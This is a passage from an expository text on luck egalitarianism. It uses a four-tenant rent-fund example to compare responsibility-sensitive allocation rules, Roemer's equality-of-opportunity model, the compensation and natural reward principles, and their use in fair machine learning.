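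Albertsen and Nielsen interpret Anderson as testing whether a policy respects people by asking whether a self-respecting person could accept it even if she were the one to suffer from it. People can accept a law that makes them wear seat belts, and perhaps one that charges them for injuries they suffer while unbelted. It is harder to imagine them accepting a policy that would leave them to bleed after a crash. By the same standard, Dev might accept having to repay the fund, but not losing his home when the fund could have prevented it.

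### Weighing responsibility against need

Many luck egalitarians answer the harshness objection by treating responsibility as one value among several. Arneson (2000), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, replied to Anderson with a view that gives extra weight to helping people who are badly off and reduces this weight if they are responsible for their condition. Knight would let urgent need outweigh the luck egalitarian principle.

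Suppose the fund turns this into a score by rating the harm of eviction from 0 to 10. Ben could stay with his brother, Ana could sleep on friends' sofas for a while, Carla and her father would both lose their home, and Dev would sleep outside. The fund then lowers Ben's and Dev's scores because it holds them responsible.

| Tenant | Harm of eviction | Score with a 50% reduction | Score with a 25% reduction |
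|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dev | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The fund pays Carla and Ana if the reduction is 50%, but Carla and Dev if it is 25%. The result changes at 40%, where Dev's score equals Ana's. The fund could not determine from the tenants' files which reduction was correct, and neither Arneson's general idea nor Knight's supplies a figure.

This rule requires more information than the strict one, because the fund has to estimate how much each person would suffer as well as how responsible they were, and put both on scales that it can multiply. Its advantage is that a small mistake about responsibility usually changes a score only slightly, though this can still decide who keeps a home when two scores are close.

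### A guaranteed floor

Fleurbaey noted that society treats injured criminals, so it seems odd to let Bert die for not wearing a helmet. One response is to guarantee everyone a minimum and let people bear the results of their choices above it. The philosopher Shlomi Segall, for example, combines luck egalitarianism with a concern for basic needs.

Knight describes three ways the state could still hold people responsible for their choices once such a safety net is in place. It could bill careless patients who can afford to pay. It could give careless patients lower priority than more careful ones when both need help. It could also stop paying for someone who repeatedly injures himself through dangerous activity, though the safety net would then no longer cover everyone.

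How a floor constrains the rent fund depends on how high the fund sets it. If the floor is a bed in a shelter and the county has beds for everyone, none of the four tenants will fall below it, and the fund can allocate its money by responsibility. It would pay Ana and Carla, and Dev would go to the shelter. If the floor is a home of one's own, all four are about to fall below it, and the fund can afford to keep only two of them housed. The higher floor protects Dev from a judgment about his drinking only if someone provides the other $4,000.

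A floor can also leave people with claims that are too weak. In a chapter of *Responsibility and Healthcare* (Davies, De Marco and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Gabriel De Marco imagines a helmetless motorcyclist who has head injuries and a pedestrian whose little finger the motorcyclist has broken. The motorcyclist might keep some claim to treatment, but one so reduced that a paramedic treats the finger first. A fund that paid Ana's $50 late fee before it kept Dev housed would make a similar mistake. De Marco suggests checking how far a policy reduces a person's claim, how many different goods the reduction affects and in how many situations it applies. For instance, Dev's drinking might lower his place in the queue for help with rent without affecting his claim to medical care.

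### Pooling the risks people choose

Ben was unlucky as well as responsible. On the earlier figures, quitting gave him a 50% chance of falling behind on his rent, so many people who took the same risk are still paying theirs. Some luck egalitarians would share the losses among everyone who took a similar risk. If 100 people quit and each paid $1,000 into a pool, the 50 who fell behind could each draw $2,000. Ben would keep his home, and each lucky quitter would bear the same cost as he did.

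Albertsen and Nielsen report a related proposal from Knight's later work, in which people should receive the expected outcome of their choices. The rent fund can't collect money from the lucky quitters, but it could try to give each applicant their expected outcome. Ben's expected loss was half of $2,000, so he would bear $1,000 and the fund would pay the rest. Dev had an 80% chance of losing his job. If losing it was certain to put him $2,000 behind, his expected loss was $1,600 and he would get $400. Ana took no gamble and would get the full $2,000. Carla was certain to lose her wages when she chose to leave work, so she would get nothing unless the fund treated caring as a special case.

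The payments come to $3,400, but Ben and Dev each need $2,000 to stay housed, so only Ana keeps her home. A rule that divides losses precisely can work well for medical bills or wages, but it works badly when a partial payment doesn't prevent the harm.

The rule also gives the least to people who took the worst risks, so it fails to help Bullet Bob. To use it, the fund would need group estimates of risk, as it would for the avoidable-risk measure, and would still have to decide whether Dev had chosen to drink.

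### Insurance and taxes in place of judgments

Another group of replies separates the principle from the rules that officials follow day to day. A state might justify certain institutions on luck egalitarian grounds and still forbid its staff to ask who was at fault. Albertsen and Nielsen give the example of using fines for reckless driving to pay for the treatment of people injured by it.

Knight defends public health care by arguing that some people will fail to insure themselves, and a humane society will feel obliged to treat them when they are hurt. Careful people would then have to pay for the careless. To prevent this, the state should tax everyone in advance and treat everyone. This argument avoids Anderson's charge of paternalism because it doesn't assume that citizens are too foolish to look after themselves. But it does assume that society ought to rescue the careless. Luck egalitarianism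 explains why everyone should contribute, but not why society has that duty.

A county could apply this to rent. If 400 tenants each paid $20 into a compulsory scheme, it would raise the $8,000 that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev need. The county would have to check that the four tenants owed the rent and couldn't pay it, but it wouldn't have to investigate Dev's drinking.

The county might still want people who take greater risks to pay more. Davies and colleagues discuss taxes on products such as cigarettes and alcohol, as well as higher health insurance premiums for people with risky habits. An advantage of a tax is that people who smoke the same amount pay the same, whether or not they get cancer. But someone who buys one cigar to celebrate a birth also pays it, and it can't cover risks that involve no purchase. An alcohol tax would collect money from Dev, but also from many moderate drinkers,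 and Ben would pay no such tax for resigning because he bought nothing. Premiums could be more precise, but to set them the county would have to ask the intrusive questions about how people live that insurance was supposed to avoid.

### How much a choice may cost

Even if officials agree that Dev is responsible for losing his job, they still have to decide what should happen to him. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti points out that holding people responsible doesn't settle which consequences they should bear, and she argues that luck egalitarians need a separate principle of stakes for that. Writers often overlook this because their examples make one consequence seem natural, such as Bert bearing the injury from his crash. A hospital could instead treat him and then send a bill or charge him a fine.

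Albertsen and Nielsen illustrate the point with an example from the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska about employees who are late for work through their own fault. An employer could dismiss them, dock their pay or make them work twice the minutes they missed. All three take responsibility into account, but most people would think they suit very different offences.

Dev has already lost his wages. If the fund refuses him, he will also lose his home and perhaps his chance of finding another job. Some welfare agencies have imposed ruinous penalties for much smaller faults. The fund could limit the cost by giving money to Ana and Carla and lending it to Ben and Dev, who would repay $50 a month for 40 months. This is close to Knight's idea of billing careless people who can afford to pay.

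Loans make mistakes less harmful, though officials would still have to judge who is responsible. If an official wrongly blamed Ana, she would owe $2,000 but keep her home. The fund would also have to check whether borrowers could afford the repayments. It would still need the full $8,000 to help all four, because a loan costs as much as a grant on the day the rent is due.

### Offering a chance first

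Several recent writers on health care would hold people responsible only after they have been offered a real opportunity to change. Under such a policy, a smoker would face no penalty until a doctor had offered help with quitting and the smoker had kept smoking. Davies and colleagues point out that this gives patients a second chance and reduces the problem of evidence, since the doctor who makes the offer knows the patient had an opportunity.

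The rent fund could treat all first applications alike and offer Dev a place in a treatment programme. If he applied again after turning down the place, he would go to the back of the queue. The fund would need a record of the offer and his response, which is far easier to obtain than an account of his childhood. It would still have to decide whether the offer was good enough, as Scanlon's view requires. The policy also doesn't help the fund choose between four people who are all applying for the first time.

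The philosopher Nir Eyal, in another chapter of the same book, thinks people who make pointlessly imprudent decisions have the strongest claim to be excused, because such decisions probably reflect poor judgment or weak willpower that isn't their fault. If Dev turned down free treatment that would have saved his job and his home, most officials would take his refusal as proof of fault, but Eyal would take it as a sign that something was wrong with Dev's ability to choose.

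Other writers distinguish risks by whether they were reasonable or useful to society. Otherwise, a policy that penalises smokers would also penalise a doctor who catches Ebola while volunteering in an epidemic. A fund that made this distinction could easily excuse Carla, but its staff would be judging which lives are worth subsidising, much as Anderson feared.

### When the money runs out

With enough money, most of these rules would keep all four tenants housed. The table is based on the earlier assumptions and one more, that the fund excuses Carla under every rule except the strict one and the one based on expected losses.

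| Rule | Result with $4,000 | Result with $8,000 | What the fund must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | Ana stays housed | Ana stays housed | Responsibility |
| Need, reduced for responsibility | Carla and either Ana or Dev stay housed | All four stay housed | Harm and responsibility |
| A home for everyone, with a lottery if money is short | Any two stay housed | All four stay housed | Risk of losing a home |
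| A home for everyone, with priority by responsibility if money is short | Ana and Carla stay housed | All four stay housed | Risk of losing a home; responsibility when money is short |
| Expected losses | Ana stays housed | Ana stays housed | The risk attached to each choice |
| Grants for some and loans for others | Two stay housed, chosen by another rule | All four stay housed, two with debts | Responsibility and ability to repay |

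If the fund can afford the floor, responsibility affects only minor matters, such as who has to repay. If it can't, responsibility may determine who loses a home, which is the result the floor was meant to prevent. The fund can avoid this by drawing lots, but then responsibility plays no part in the decision.

Knight finds it incredible that anyone would ignore responsibility in such cases. He gives the example of a transplant service choosing between a patient whose organ failed through bad luck and one who has already ruined several replacements by drinking. Andreas Albertsen, whom De Marco quotes, adds that the harshness comes from the shortage, since someone will go without an organ under any rule. De Marco accepts this but notes that the rule still determines who goes without. Even if the rule reduces a person's claim only slightly, a small difference in responsibility can decide whether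 they get a transplant.

One compromise is to use responsibility only to break ties. If the fund has already paid Carla, and Ana and Dev are equal in every other respect, Ana gets the remaining money. Responsibility then matters less often, but Dev still loses just as much when it does.

Segall has suggested a weighted lottery, which would give everyone some chance of getting the money. Suppose Ana and Carla have two tickets each, Ben and Dev have one each, and the fund draws two different winners. Ana and Carla would each have about a 63% chance of winning, and Ben and Dev about 37%. The fund would still need to measure responsibility to decide how many tickets each person gets, and if Dev won and Ana lost, it would have to explain to Ana why it had paid him instead of her.

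De Marco points out that when money is short, wrongly excusing one applicant may be too harsh on the next person in the queue. Making officials more reluctant to find applicants at fault would therefore protect Dev partly at Ana's expense.

Rahim, in *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation*, would let responsibility affect allocation only where officials can identify a true choice and are unlikely to make existing disadvantages worse. Her example is people who injure themselves in dangerous holiday activities, since they are less likely to be poor. Ben's resignation might count as a true choice, but Dev's drinking probably would not. However, almost everyone who applies to a rent fund is already short of money, so even Ben's case would probably fail her second condition.

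## Economic models of effort and reward

Most of the rules considered so far need an official to judge how responsible Dev is for his drinking. Economists have looked for ways to calculate what society owes people without interviewing anyone.

Dworkin suggested an imaginary insurance market. Before birth, each person has a representative who knows their tastes and attitude to risk, but not what talents, health or family they will have. The representatives all have the same amount to spend on insurance against bad luck in any of these. The state then taxes and pays real people according to the policies their representatives would have bought.

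Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, show that this scheme can help the wrong person. In their example, Andrea is healthy, while Bob's handicap means he needs $2 to gain the welfare Andrea gains from $1. Their representatives dislike risk only moderately and have an even chance of representing Andrea or Bob, so they arrange to have more money in the life where money does more good. Andrea ends up with two-thirds of the combined wealth and Bob with one-third, although the scheme was meant to compensate people like Bob.

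### Types, effort, policy and outcome

In 1993, the economist John Roemer proposed a different model, which compares people with others who had the same start in life. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) writes the outcome as a function u(C, e, φ), where C is a person's circumstances, e is their effort and φ is the state's policy. The outcome could be income, life expectancy or anything else the state can measure and wants people to have an equal opportunity to achieve. Everyone with the same circumstances belongs to the same type.

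In one of his examples, the outcome is how much a person can earn. A child's type is her parents' social and economic status, effort is how many years she stays at school, and policy is how much the state spends per pupil in each neighbourhood. The state should spend more in poor neighbourhoods, so that people who make the same effort can earn the same wage whatever their parents' status.

Years at school are not a fair measure of effort, however, because children from poor families tend to leave earlier because of their poverty. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within her type. Suppose that effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but exceeds only a quarter of those in the advantaged type. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person who made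 this effort tried very hard and an advantaged person who made the same effort did not.

Comparing people by their rank within their type assumes that the types don't differ in anything their members are responsible for. If one type had more determined people than another, their ranks would not show it. Roemer answers that people don't choose their type, so they aren't responsible for how effort is distributed within it.

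To find the best policy, he compares the outcomes of different types at each rank:

1. Pick a rank, such as the 60th centile, and find which type has the worst outcome there.
2. Do the same at every other rank, and average these worst outcomes.
3. Choose the policy that makes this average as high as possible.

If v_t(p, φ) is the outcome at rank p in type t under policy φ, with p running from 0 to 1, the formula is:

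φ* = arg max_φ ∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp

The "min" finds the worst-off type at each rank, the integral averages over ranks, and "arg max" picks the policy with the highest result. The table applies the formula to three invented policies, with two types of equal size, three ranks, and outcomes given as annual incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Policy | Advantaged type (low, middle, high rank) | Disadvantaged type (low, middle, high rank) | Average income | Average of the worse outcome at each rank | Lowest income |
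|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40 | 10, 15, 20 | 22.5 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 17, 25, 33 | 12, 19, 26 | 22 | 19 | 12 |
| C | 16, 18, 20 | 14, 16, 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest average income, would choose A. Someone who cared only about the poorest individual would choose C. Roemer's formula selects B, which narrows the gaps between types while leaving large rewards for effort within each one. Policy C makes the types more equal, but at lower incomes, and Roemer wants to equalise opportunities at the highest level possible. He accepts that this may lower average income, as B does here compared with A.

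Averaging over ranks is a compromise, because the policy that is best for people at the 20th centile usually differs from the one that is best at the 80th. Roemer says the state could instead find the best policy for each rank and average those policies, or maximise the average outcome of the worst-off type. He has no strong preference among the three approaches and says that ease of computation sometimes decides the choice.

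### The professor and the steelworker

In a 1995 essay for Boston Review, Roemer applied the model to how much of a smoker's lung cancer treatment society should pay for. Society first lists the factors influencing smoking that it regards as beyond a person's control. Roemer's list is age, ethnicity, gender and occupation. People who share all four characteristics form a type, such as 60-year-old white female college professors or 60-year-old black male steelworkers.

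Suppose the median professor has smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. Half the members of each type smoked less than that, so Roemer regards the two as having acted with comparable responsibility. If society pays all the median professor's medical costs, it should also pay all the median steelworker's. Two smokers at the 80th percentile of their types should also get the same degree of support as each other, though less than the median smokers get. Roemer adds that equal support need not mean the same number of dollars, since professors and steelworkers have different incomes.

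If a professor and a steelworker had both smoked for 20 years, society would treat the steelworker more generously, because he smoked for less time than the median for his type and the professor smoked for more than the median for hers. Roemer supports this with the extreme case in which every 60-year-old steelworker has smoked for 30 years. Roemer would say that not smoking had never really been open to any of them, even though nothing physically stopped them.

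Roemer acknowledges that society cannot treat the types equally at every centile at once, so he needs a compromise such as the formula. Society would also spend far more on steelworkers than on professors, because people who smoke for 30 years get lung cancer much more often.

Ranks are less sensitive than raw numbers to some kinds of misreporting. If every steelworker understated his smoking by five years, nobody's rank would change. But if only some did, they would move ahead of their honest colleagues. Because ranks compare people only with others of their type, a type as a whole gets no credit for improving. If all steelworkers smoked for ten years less, half of them would still be above the group's median.

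### What the list leaves out

Roemer lets each society list the factors that count as circumstances, and does not try to settle what people can really control. He expects the United States to choose a shorter list than Sweden. Everything left off the list counts as effort in the model.

His smoking example illustrates the problem because its list omits how susceptible a person is to nicotine addiction. Nobody chooses this susceptibility, and it might explain much of the difference between steelworkers. Suppose five of ten steelworkers are highly susceptible.

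| Steelworkers | Years smoked |
|---|---|
| Not highly susceptible | 10, 16, 22, 28, 34 |
| Highly susceptible | 26, 32, 38, 42, 46 |

The median for all ten is 30 years of smoking. If society covers everyone at or below the median, it pays for Frank, who is not highly susceptible and smoked for 28 years, but not for Pete, who is highly susceptible and smoked for 32. Once susceptibility is on the list, the highly susceptible men and the rest become separate types, with medians of 38 and 22 years. Pete is now below the median for his type and gets his treatment, while Frank is above the median for his and loses it, although neither man has changed his behavior. Leaving susceptibility off the list made Pete's disadvantage look like a lack of willpower.

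The same could happen to Dev. Suppose he turned up for 80% of his shifts. That might put him near the bottom among all workers but above the median among people whose parents drank heavily. The fund would judge him careless or fairly determined, depending on whether it recorded his parents' drinking.

Even Ana could be misjudged if the fund uses a shortcut that makes the model easier to apply. Roemer assumes that more effort always produces a better outcome and that only effort varies within a type. A person at the 60th centile for income in her type must then be at the 60th centile for effort, so the state can calculate the best policy from incomes alone. Roemer admits that this method does not distinguish effort from luck. Ana's layoff reduced her income, so unless layoffs are on the list of circumstances, the calculation would treat her as having made little effort.

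Roemer calls it politically conservative to assume that effort explains whatever the listed circumstances don't, because this credits effort with too much and so compensates disadvantaged types too little. It also makes estimates of how much inequality comes from circumstances too low. The undercompensation is an average effect on a type, and an incomplete list of circumstances can also favour an individual who has no claim to the advantage, as it favoured Frank at Pete's expense.

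A longer list of circumstances helps only if there are enough people. Roemer's *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2023–24) gives an example with five circumstances. Sex, race and an urban or rural upbringing have two values each, while IQ and parental income have four each, which makes 128 types. A population of about a million would have around 8,000 people in each type, enough to see how incomes are spread. Swedish registers support more than a thousand types, but no developing country has data that fine. A rent fund with records on 1,000 past tenants would have about eight people per type, so moving one place would change a tenant's rank by about 12 centiles.

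If the list of circumstances included every cause of a person's behaviour, each type would contain one person, and the model would have no effort left to compare or reward. The regress argument ended in the same place. Roemer stops well before that point. He is a compatibilist, and he opposed a collaborator's proposal to count brain scans as circumstances, arguing that every action has a matching brain state whether or not the person is responsible for it. He would use such data to excuse someone only if he also had a causal theory of the action.

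Roemer thinks there should be an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, and that everything a person did before then should count as a circumstance. On that view, Dev is not responsible for starting to drink at fourteen, or for any effect that had on his schooling. Roemer recognises that this would have "quite radical implications" for redistribution among adults, and he would prefer societies to do more for children so that fewer adults need compensation.

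### Objections to the model

Boston Review published Roemer's essay with responses from nine writers, including Scanlon, Hurley, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and the economists Robert Solow and Eric Maskin, and a final reply from Roemer. In other work, Scanlon and Hurley developed views that challenge different parts of the model.

Scanlon's account of choice concerns how good a person's options were, whereas a rank shows only what the person did compared with others. Suppose a steelworks offered an excellent free course for quitting smoking and nearly everyone ignored it. The median steelworker would still have smoked for about 30 years, and under Roemer's model he would be excused as fully as if the course had never existed. Scanlon might say that the steelworker had a fair chance to stop and has little to complain about. Roemer could reply that if nearly everyone in a type ignores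 such an offer, something about their circumstances probably explains it. That is plausible for a large group, but it assumes that a whole group can never be at fault.

Metapsychology describes the second half of Hurley's book as a sustained argument against Cohen and Roemer's luck-neutralising egalitarianism. Her objection that removing luck does not specify any distribution has some force against Roemer's formula. The formula does specify a distribution, but only because its "min" gives priority to the worst-off type at each rank. That priority expresses a commitment to equality that doesn't follow from anything about luck. Roemer and Trannoy accept a similar point about Rawls. They argue that an egalitarian rule can't be derived from rationality and impartiality without a further premise of solidarity, which some people will reject.

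In the Boston Review essay, Roemer also considers a child from a poor home without books who grows up caring little for education and regards this as part of who he is. Dworkin, as Roemer reads him, would hold the child responsible for this preference and for the low income that follows. Roemer would compensate the child, however he regards the preference, because society can see that his home shaped it. A libertarian would object that parents are entitled to pass on advantages they earned honestly. Roemer grants that this position may be coherent but says it is incompatible with equal opportunity, since children's prospects would still differ for reasons they can't control.

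Anderson and Norman Daniels complained that inquiries into responsibility are intrusive. Roemer replies that the state can use the model to set budgets without questioning individuals. In his example, rich people get cancer, while poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis, and everyone's risk depends partly on how healthily they live. The health ministry has to divide a fixed budget between the two diseases so that rich and poor people who live equally healthily have the same life expectancy. It can still require doctors to give the same treatment to everyone who has the same disease at the same severity. If it needs private details to calculate the best division, it can collect them from a small random sample.

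This method suits a ministry dividing money between diseases. A county could also use it to decide how much to spend on tenants and how much on treatment for people who drink. The method does not help a fund that must choose between Ana and Dev, because the fund would have to know each person's type and rank.

Roemer is also untroubled by philosophers' examples in which a missing circumstance makes someone look lazy. He says that these philosophers hold social science to the standard of an ideal theory, when policymakers only want to get things approximately right. An error about a few pupils may hardly matter when a state sets school budgets, since the extra teachers help everyone in the neighbourhood. An error would matter more for Pete's hospital bill, because his treatment depends entirely on his own rank.

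### Compensation against natural reward

Economists who followed Roemer and Fleurbaey distinguish two principles of responsibility-sensitive fairness. The compensation principle requires people who exert equal effort to end up equally well off. The natural reward principle requires people with equal circumstances to receive equal transfers, whatever their effort, so that the state does not change the rewards of effort.

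Roemer's Boston Review essay illustrates natural reward with a family. A dying parent has given three children equal opportunities, spending extra time and money on those who needed it. One now wants to teach music, another to climb Everest and a third to become a concert violinist. Roemer suggests that most people would divide the estate equally because the children are responsible for their ambitions, even though the aspiring teacher is far more likely to succeed than the others.

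The two principles can contradict each other, even though both sound reasonable. In this example, four people have circumstances and effort that are each valued at 1 or 3, and each person's outcome is the product of the two. The last column shows what happens if the outcome is their sum instead.

| Person | Circumstance | Effort | Outcome if multiplied | Outcome if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
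| Flo | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gus | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hana | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Start with the multiplied outcomes. Natural reward requires Ed and Flo to receive the same transfer, which we can call a, and Gus and Hana to receive the same transfer, b. A negative transfer is a tax. Compensation requires Ed and Gus to end up equal, because both made a low effort:

1 + a = 3 + b, so a − b = 2.

It also requires Flo and Hana to end up equal, because both made a high effort:

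3 + a = 9 + b, so a − b = 6.

The gap between the two transfers can't be both 2 and 6, so no pair of transfers satisfies both principles. With the added outcomes, the disadvantage is 2 at either level of effort. The state can give Ed and Flo 1 each and take 1 each from Gus and Hana, leaving both low-effort people with 3 and both high-effort people with 5.

In the 1990s, Fleurbaey and the economist Walter Bossert showed that compensation and natural reward are compatible for every population only if the outcome is the sum of one part that depends on circumstances and another that depends on effort. As in the small case, compensation requires the transfer gap at each level of effort to equal the difference that circumstances make at that level. Natural reward allows only one gap for all levels, so both principles can hold only if circumstances make the same difference at every level of effort.

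That condition often fails. A year of study is probably worth more in a good school than in a bad one, and someone with a car and free childcare gains more from an extra hour of job-hunting than someone without them. When good circumstances make effort more productive, a state has to give up part of one principle.

### Two compromises

Fleurbaey and others have proposed rules that keep one principle intact and apply the other only at a chosen reference point. One of these rules, conditional equality, keeps natural reward. The state picks a reference level of effort and sets transfers so that people who make that effort end up equal, whatever their circumstances. Everyone in the same circumstances gets the same transfer, regardless of effort.

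Egalitarian equivalence preserves compensation. The state picks a reference circumstance and works out what each person's effort would have produced in it. It then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone so that the total matches the money available. For example, if everyone had a circumstance of 1, Ed and Gus would each produce 1 and Flo and Hana would each produce 3, a total of 8. The real total is 16, so each person gets 2 more than they would have produced in that circumstance.

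| Rule | Ed | Flo | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Equal outcomes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The outcome of conditional equality depends heavily on the reference effort. With a reference effort of 3, Gus is left with nothing, because the rule taxes him as if he had made good use of his advantages. With a reference effort of 1, he keeps 2, but Hana ends up with twice as much as Flo, who tried just as hard.

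Under egalitarian equivalence, the reference circumstance determines the reward for effort. High effort is worth 2 more than low effort if the reference is poor circumstances, and 6 more if it is good circumstances. The data cannot show which reference is right. Someone who thinks Ed and Gus should not fall too far behind will prefer poor circumstances as the reference, and someone who thinks Hana has already lost enough will prefer good circumstances.

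### How much should effort earn?

The last line of the table also satisfies the compensation principle, because if everyone has 4, people who made equal efforts are equally well off. The principle therefore doesn't by itself require any reward for effort.

Roemer's original formula leaves this almost as open. If the state can move money between the four people without reducing the total, the formula averages the worse outcome at low effort and the worse outcome at high effort. The average is 4 for equal outcomes (4 and 4) and for both versions of egalitarian equivalence (3 and 5, or 1 and 7). Both versions of conditional equality score lower, at 3. But leaving Ed with 4 scores the same as leaving him with 1, because the formula gives a dollar the same weight at every rank. Roemer describes his criterion as egalitarian about differences that come from circumstances and utilitarian about differences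 that come from effort.

In practice, the state usually can't move money so freely, since high taxes may discourage people from working. The formula would then select the reward for effort that produced the highest average of the worst outcomes. People who try harder would earn more because rewarding effort raises incomes, not because they deserve a particular sum.

In 2012 Roemer amended his criterion and contrasted it with Fleurbaey's preferred approach, which grew out of the economic theory of fair allocation. Fleurbaey replied in the same journal issue. They disagreed partly about whether to hold people responsible for their preferences. Roemer objected to doing so, which fits his earlier remark that family resources shape what people come to want. Fleurbaey defended respect for individual preferences as a powerful guide to how much effort should earn.

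Suppose Ed and Flo had the same start, but Ed would rather have free time than money. If the state respects both preferences, it has no reason to subsidise his leisure or tax her work, so it gives them the same transfer. This argument for natural reward is weaker if Ed values free time only because nobody he grew up with ever got a decent job. Roemer would then want to treat that upbringing as a circumstance, so Ed and Flo might no longer count as having had the same start.

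In his reply, Fleurbaey also raises the worry that a criterion may be too harsh on people who fail to make good use of their opportunities. One way to soften Roemer's formula is to give extra weight to low outcomes, for example by averaging the square roots of the outcomes. Equal outcomes of 4 and 4 then score 2, outcomes of 3 and 5 score about 1.98, and outcomes of 1 and 7 score about 1.82. The softer formula protects Ed and Gus, but if taxes had no effect on how hard people worked, complete equality would always score highest. Anyone who thinks effort should earn something in its own right has to add that as a separate requirement.

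The philosopher Christine Sypnowich, in Boston Review's *equality matters* (2023), takes this doubt further, arguing that equality of opportunity is an inadequate ideal because it leads to policies under which only individual choice should affect people's shares. Roemer answered in the same forum that the theory is a flexible tool. Ed's results range from 1 to 4 under rules that all satisfy compensation, which supports Roemer's description. This range also means that a government could say it had equalised opportunities and still leave Ed with almost nothing.

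### Decisions for a designer

Roemer writes that a researcher applying his model must first choose the outcome, the circumstances, how finely to divide people into types, and which policies to consider. For a rent fund, even the outcome is hard to choose. The obvious choice is whether a tenant still has a home after a year, but the shortcut of inferring effort from outcomes needs an outcome with many levels. This one has only two, so most members of a type would tie. The fund could instead use months of employment or rent paid, which have more levels but also depend on layoffs and illness. Machine learning researchers have adapted the rank rule to predictions, where similar choices arise.

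The list of circumstances would need approval from someone with the authority to set it, because it determines whether Dev's upbringing or Carla's duty to her father counts in their favour. If the fund can only pay $2,000 or nothing, it can't make the small adjustments that either compromise requires, but it can get closer if it can also offer loans, part payments or a place in a treatment programme.

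The designer also has to choose between the two principles, and the choice affects what the fund needs to know. Compensation depends on each tenant's effort, so the fund would have to measure Dev's drinking or attendance and compare him with others of his type. Natural reward sets one payment for each type. Under conditional equality, the fund would have to estimate how much a childhood with heavy drinkers reduces the income of people who make the reference effort. It would then pay Dev the same as a sober tenant with a similar childhood, so nobody would have to decide whether Dev could have stopped drinking.

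If Ana and Ben had similar childhoods and layoffs are not on the list, the fund would pay them the same amount, even though he resigned and she was laid off. This might surprise people who expected a principle about responsibility to reward careful tenants. The fund would not cover the wages Ben gave up by resigning or the wages Ana lost in her layoff. It could compensate Ana for her layoff only by adding layoffs to the list and finding out which tenants had really been laid off.

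## Turning the principle into rules for algorithms

Roemer's model compares policies by their results for whole types. A predictive model also makes mistakes that help or hurt individuals. A lender's model may reject someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who won't. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) used the economic models to work out how such gains and losses should be distributed. They treated the predictive model as the policy and asked whether people alike in effort have the same prospects under it.

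### What people should get and what they do get

The method starts by dividing everything recorded about a person into two sets. Arbitrary features, such as race, gender and perhaps postcode, are things the person should not be held responsible for. Accountable features, such as job-related education and experience, can justify unequal results.

Her effort-based utility, d, is what she should receive on the strength of her accountable features alone. Her actual utility, a, is what she receives once the model has made its prediction. The gap between them is her advantage:

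u = a − d

Suppose an employee's education and experience justify a salary of $50,000, but her employer follows a model's prediction and pays her $46,000. Her advantage is −$4,000. A colleague who should earn $40,000 but is paid $43,000 has an advantage of $3,000. Heidari and colleagues accept that any real model will produce such gaps, so they require only that people with the same effort-based utility have the same chances of gaining or losing, regardless of their arbitrary features.

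The paper takes as given which features count as circumstance and which as effort. Heidari and colleagues leave that division to experts and the people affected, and cite Roemer's proposal that societies settle it democratically. They also assume that someone can estimate effort-based utility, which nobody can observe. Before using the method, a rent fund would therefore have to decide whether Dev should answer for his drinking and, if so, what he should receive.

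### Alice, Anna, Bob and Ben

"The same effort" can mean two things. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank within gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | First |
| Anna | 3 | Second |
| Bob | 5 | Second |
| Ben | 7 | First |

In the version they call Rawlsian, effort is the number of years of study, so Alice and Bob, who have studied for equally long, should have the same job prospects. The luck egalitarian version uses Roemer's ranks, so Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, and Bob the same as Anna, who has studied for two years less than he has. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice.

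As with Roemer's smokers, the ranks could change if the employer added another circumstance, such as family wealth.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstance. They describe a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard. Her family notices and trains her, so she practises harder still. Her skill is due to both her family and her own work, and there is no sensible way to divide it between them. A designer who had to label "years of acrobatic training" as effort or circumstance would be wrong either way.

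They prefer Roemer's ranks because ranking doesn't require splitting anyone's skill into two parts. But they object that it gives an employer no way to choose between the best person in one group and the best in another. Roemer could answer that equal ranks mean equal claims, so the employer may pick either. This is reasonable for a university that can admit the top students from every group, and Arif Khan and colleagues recommend ranking for admissions. It is less useful to a bank, which needs borrowers who will repay rather than those who would have if they had grown up in better circumstances.

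The law also restricts the groups within which an organisation may rank people. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that ranked test scores within each gender would normally break this rule. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Parental income is not on the 1991 Act's list, so employers have more freedom to rank applicants within income groups. The law therefore often prevents organisations from adjusting rankings for the circumstances that are most clearly outside a person's control.

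### Two fairness rules and what they assume

In machine learning, the label is the outcome a model is trained to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. Equality of odds requires that people with the same label have the same chance of each prediction, whatever group they belong to. Predictive value parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of each label.

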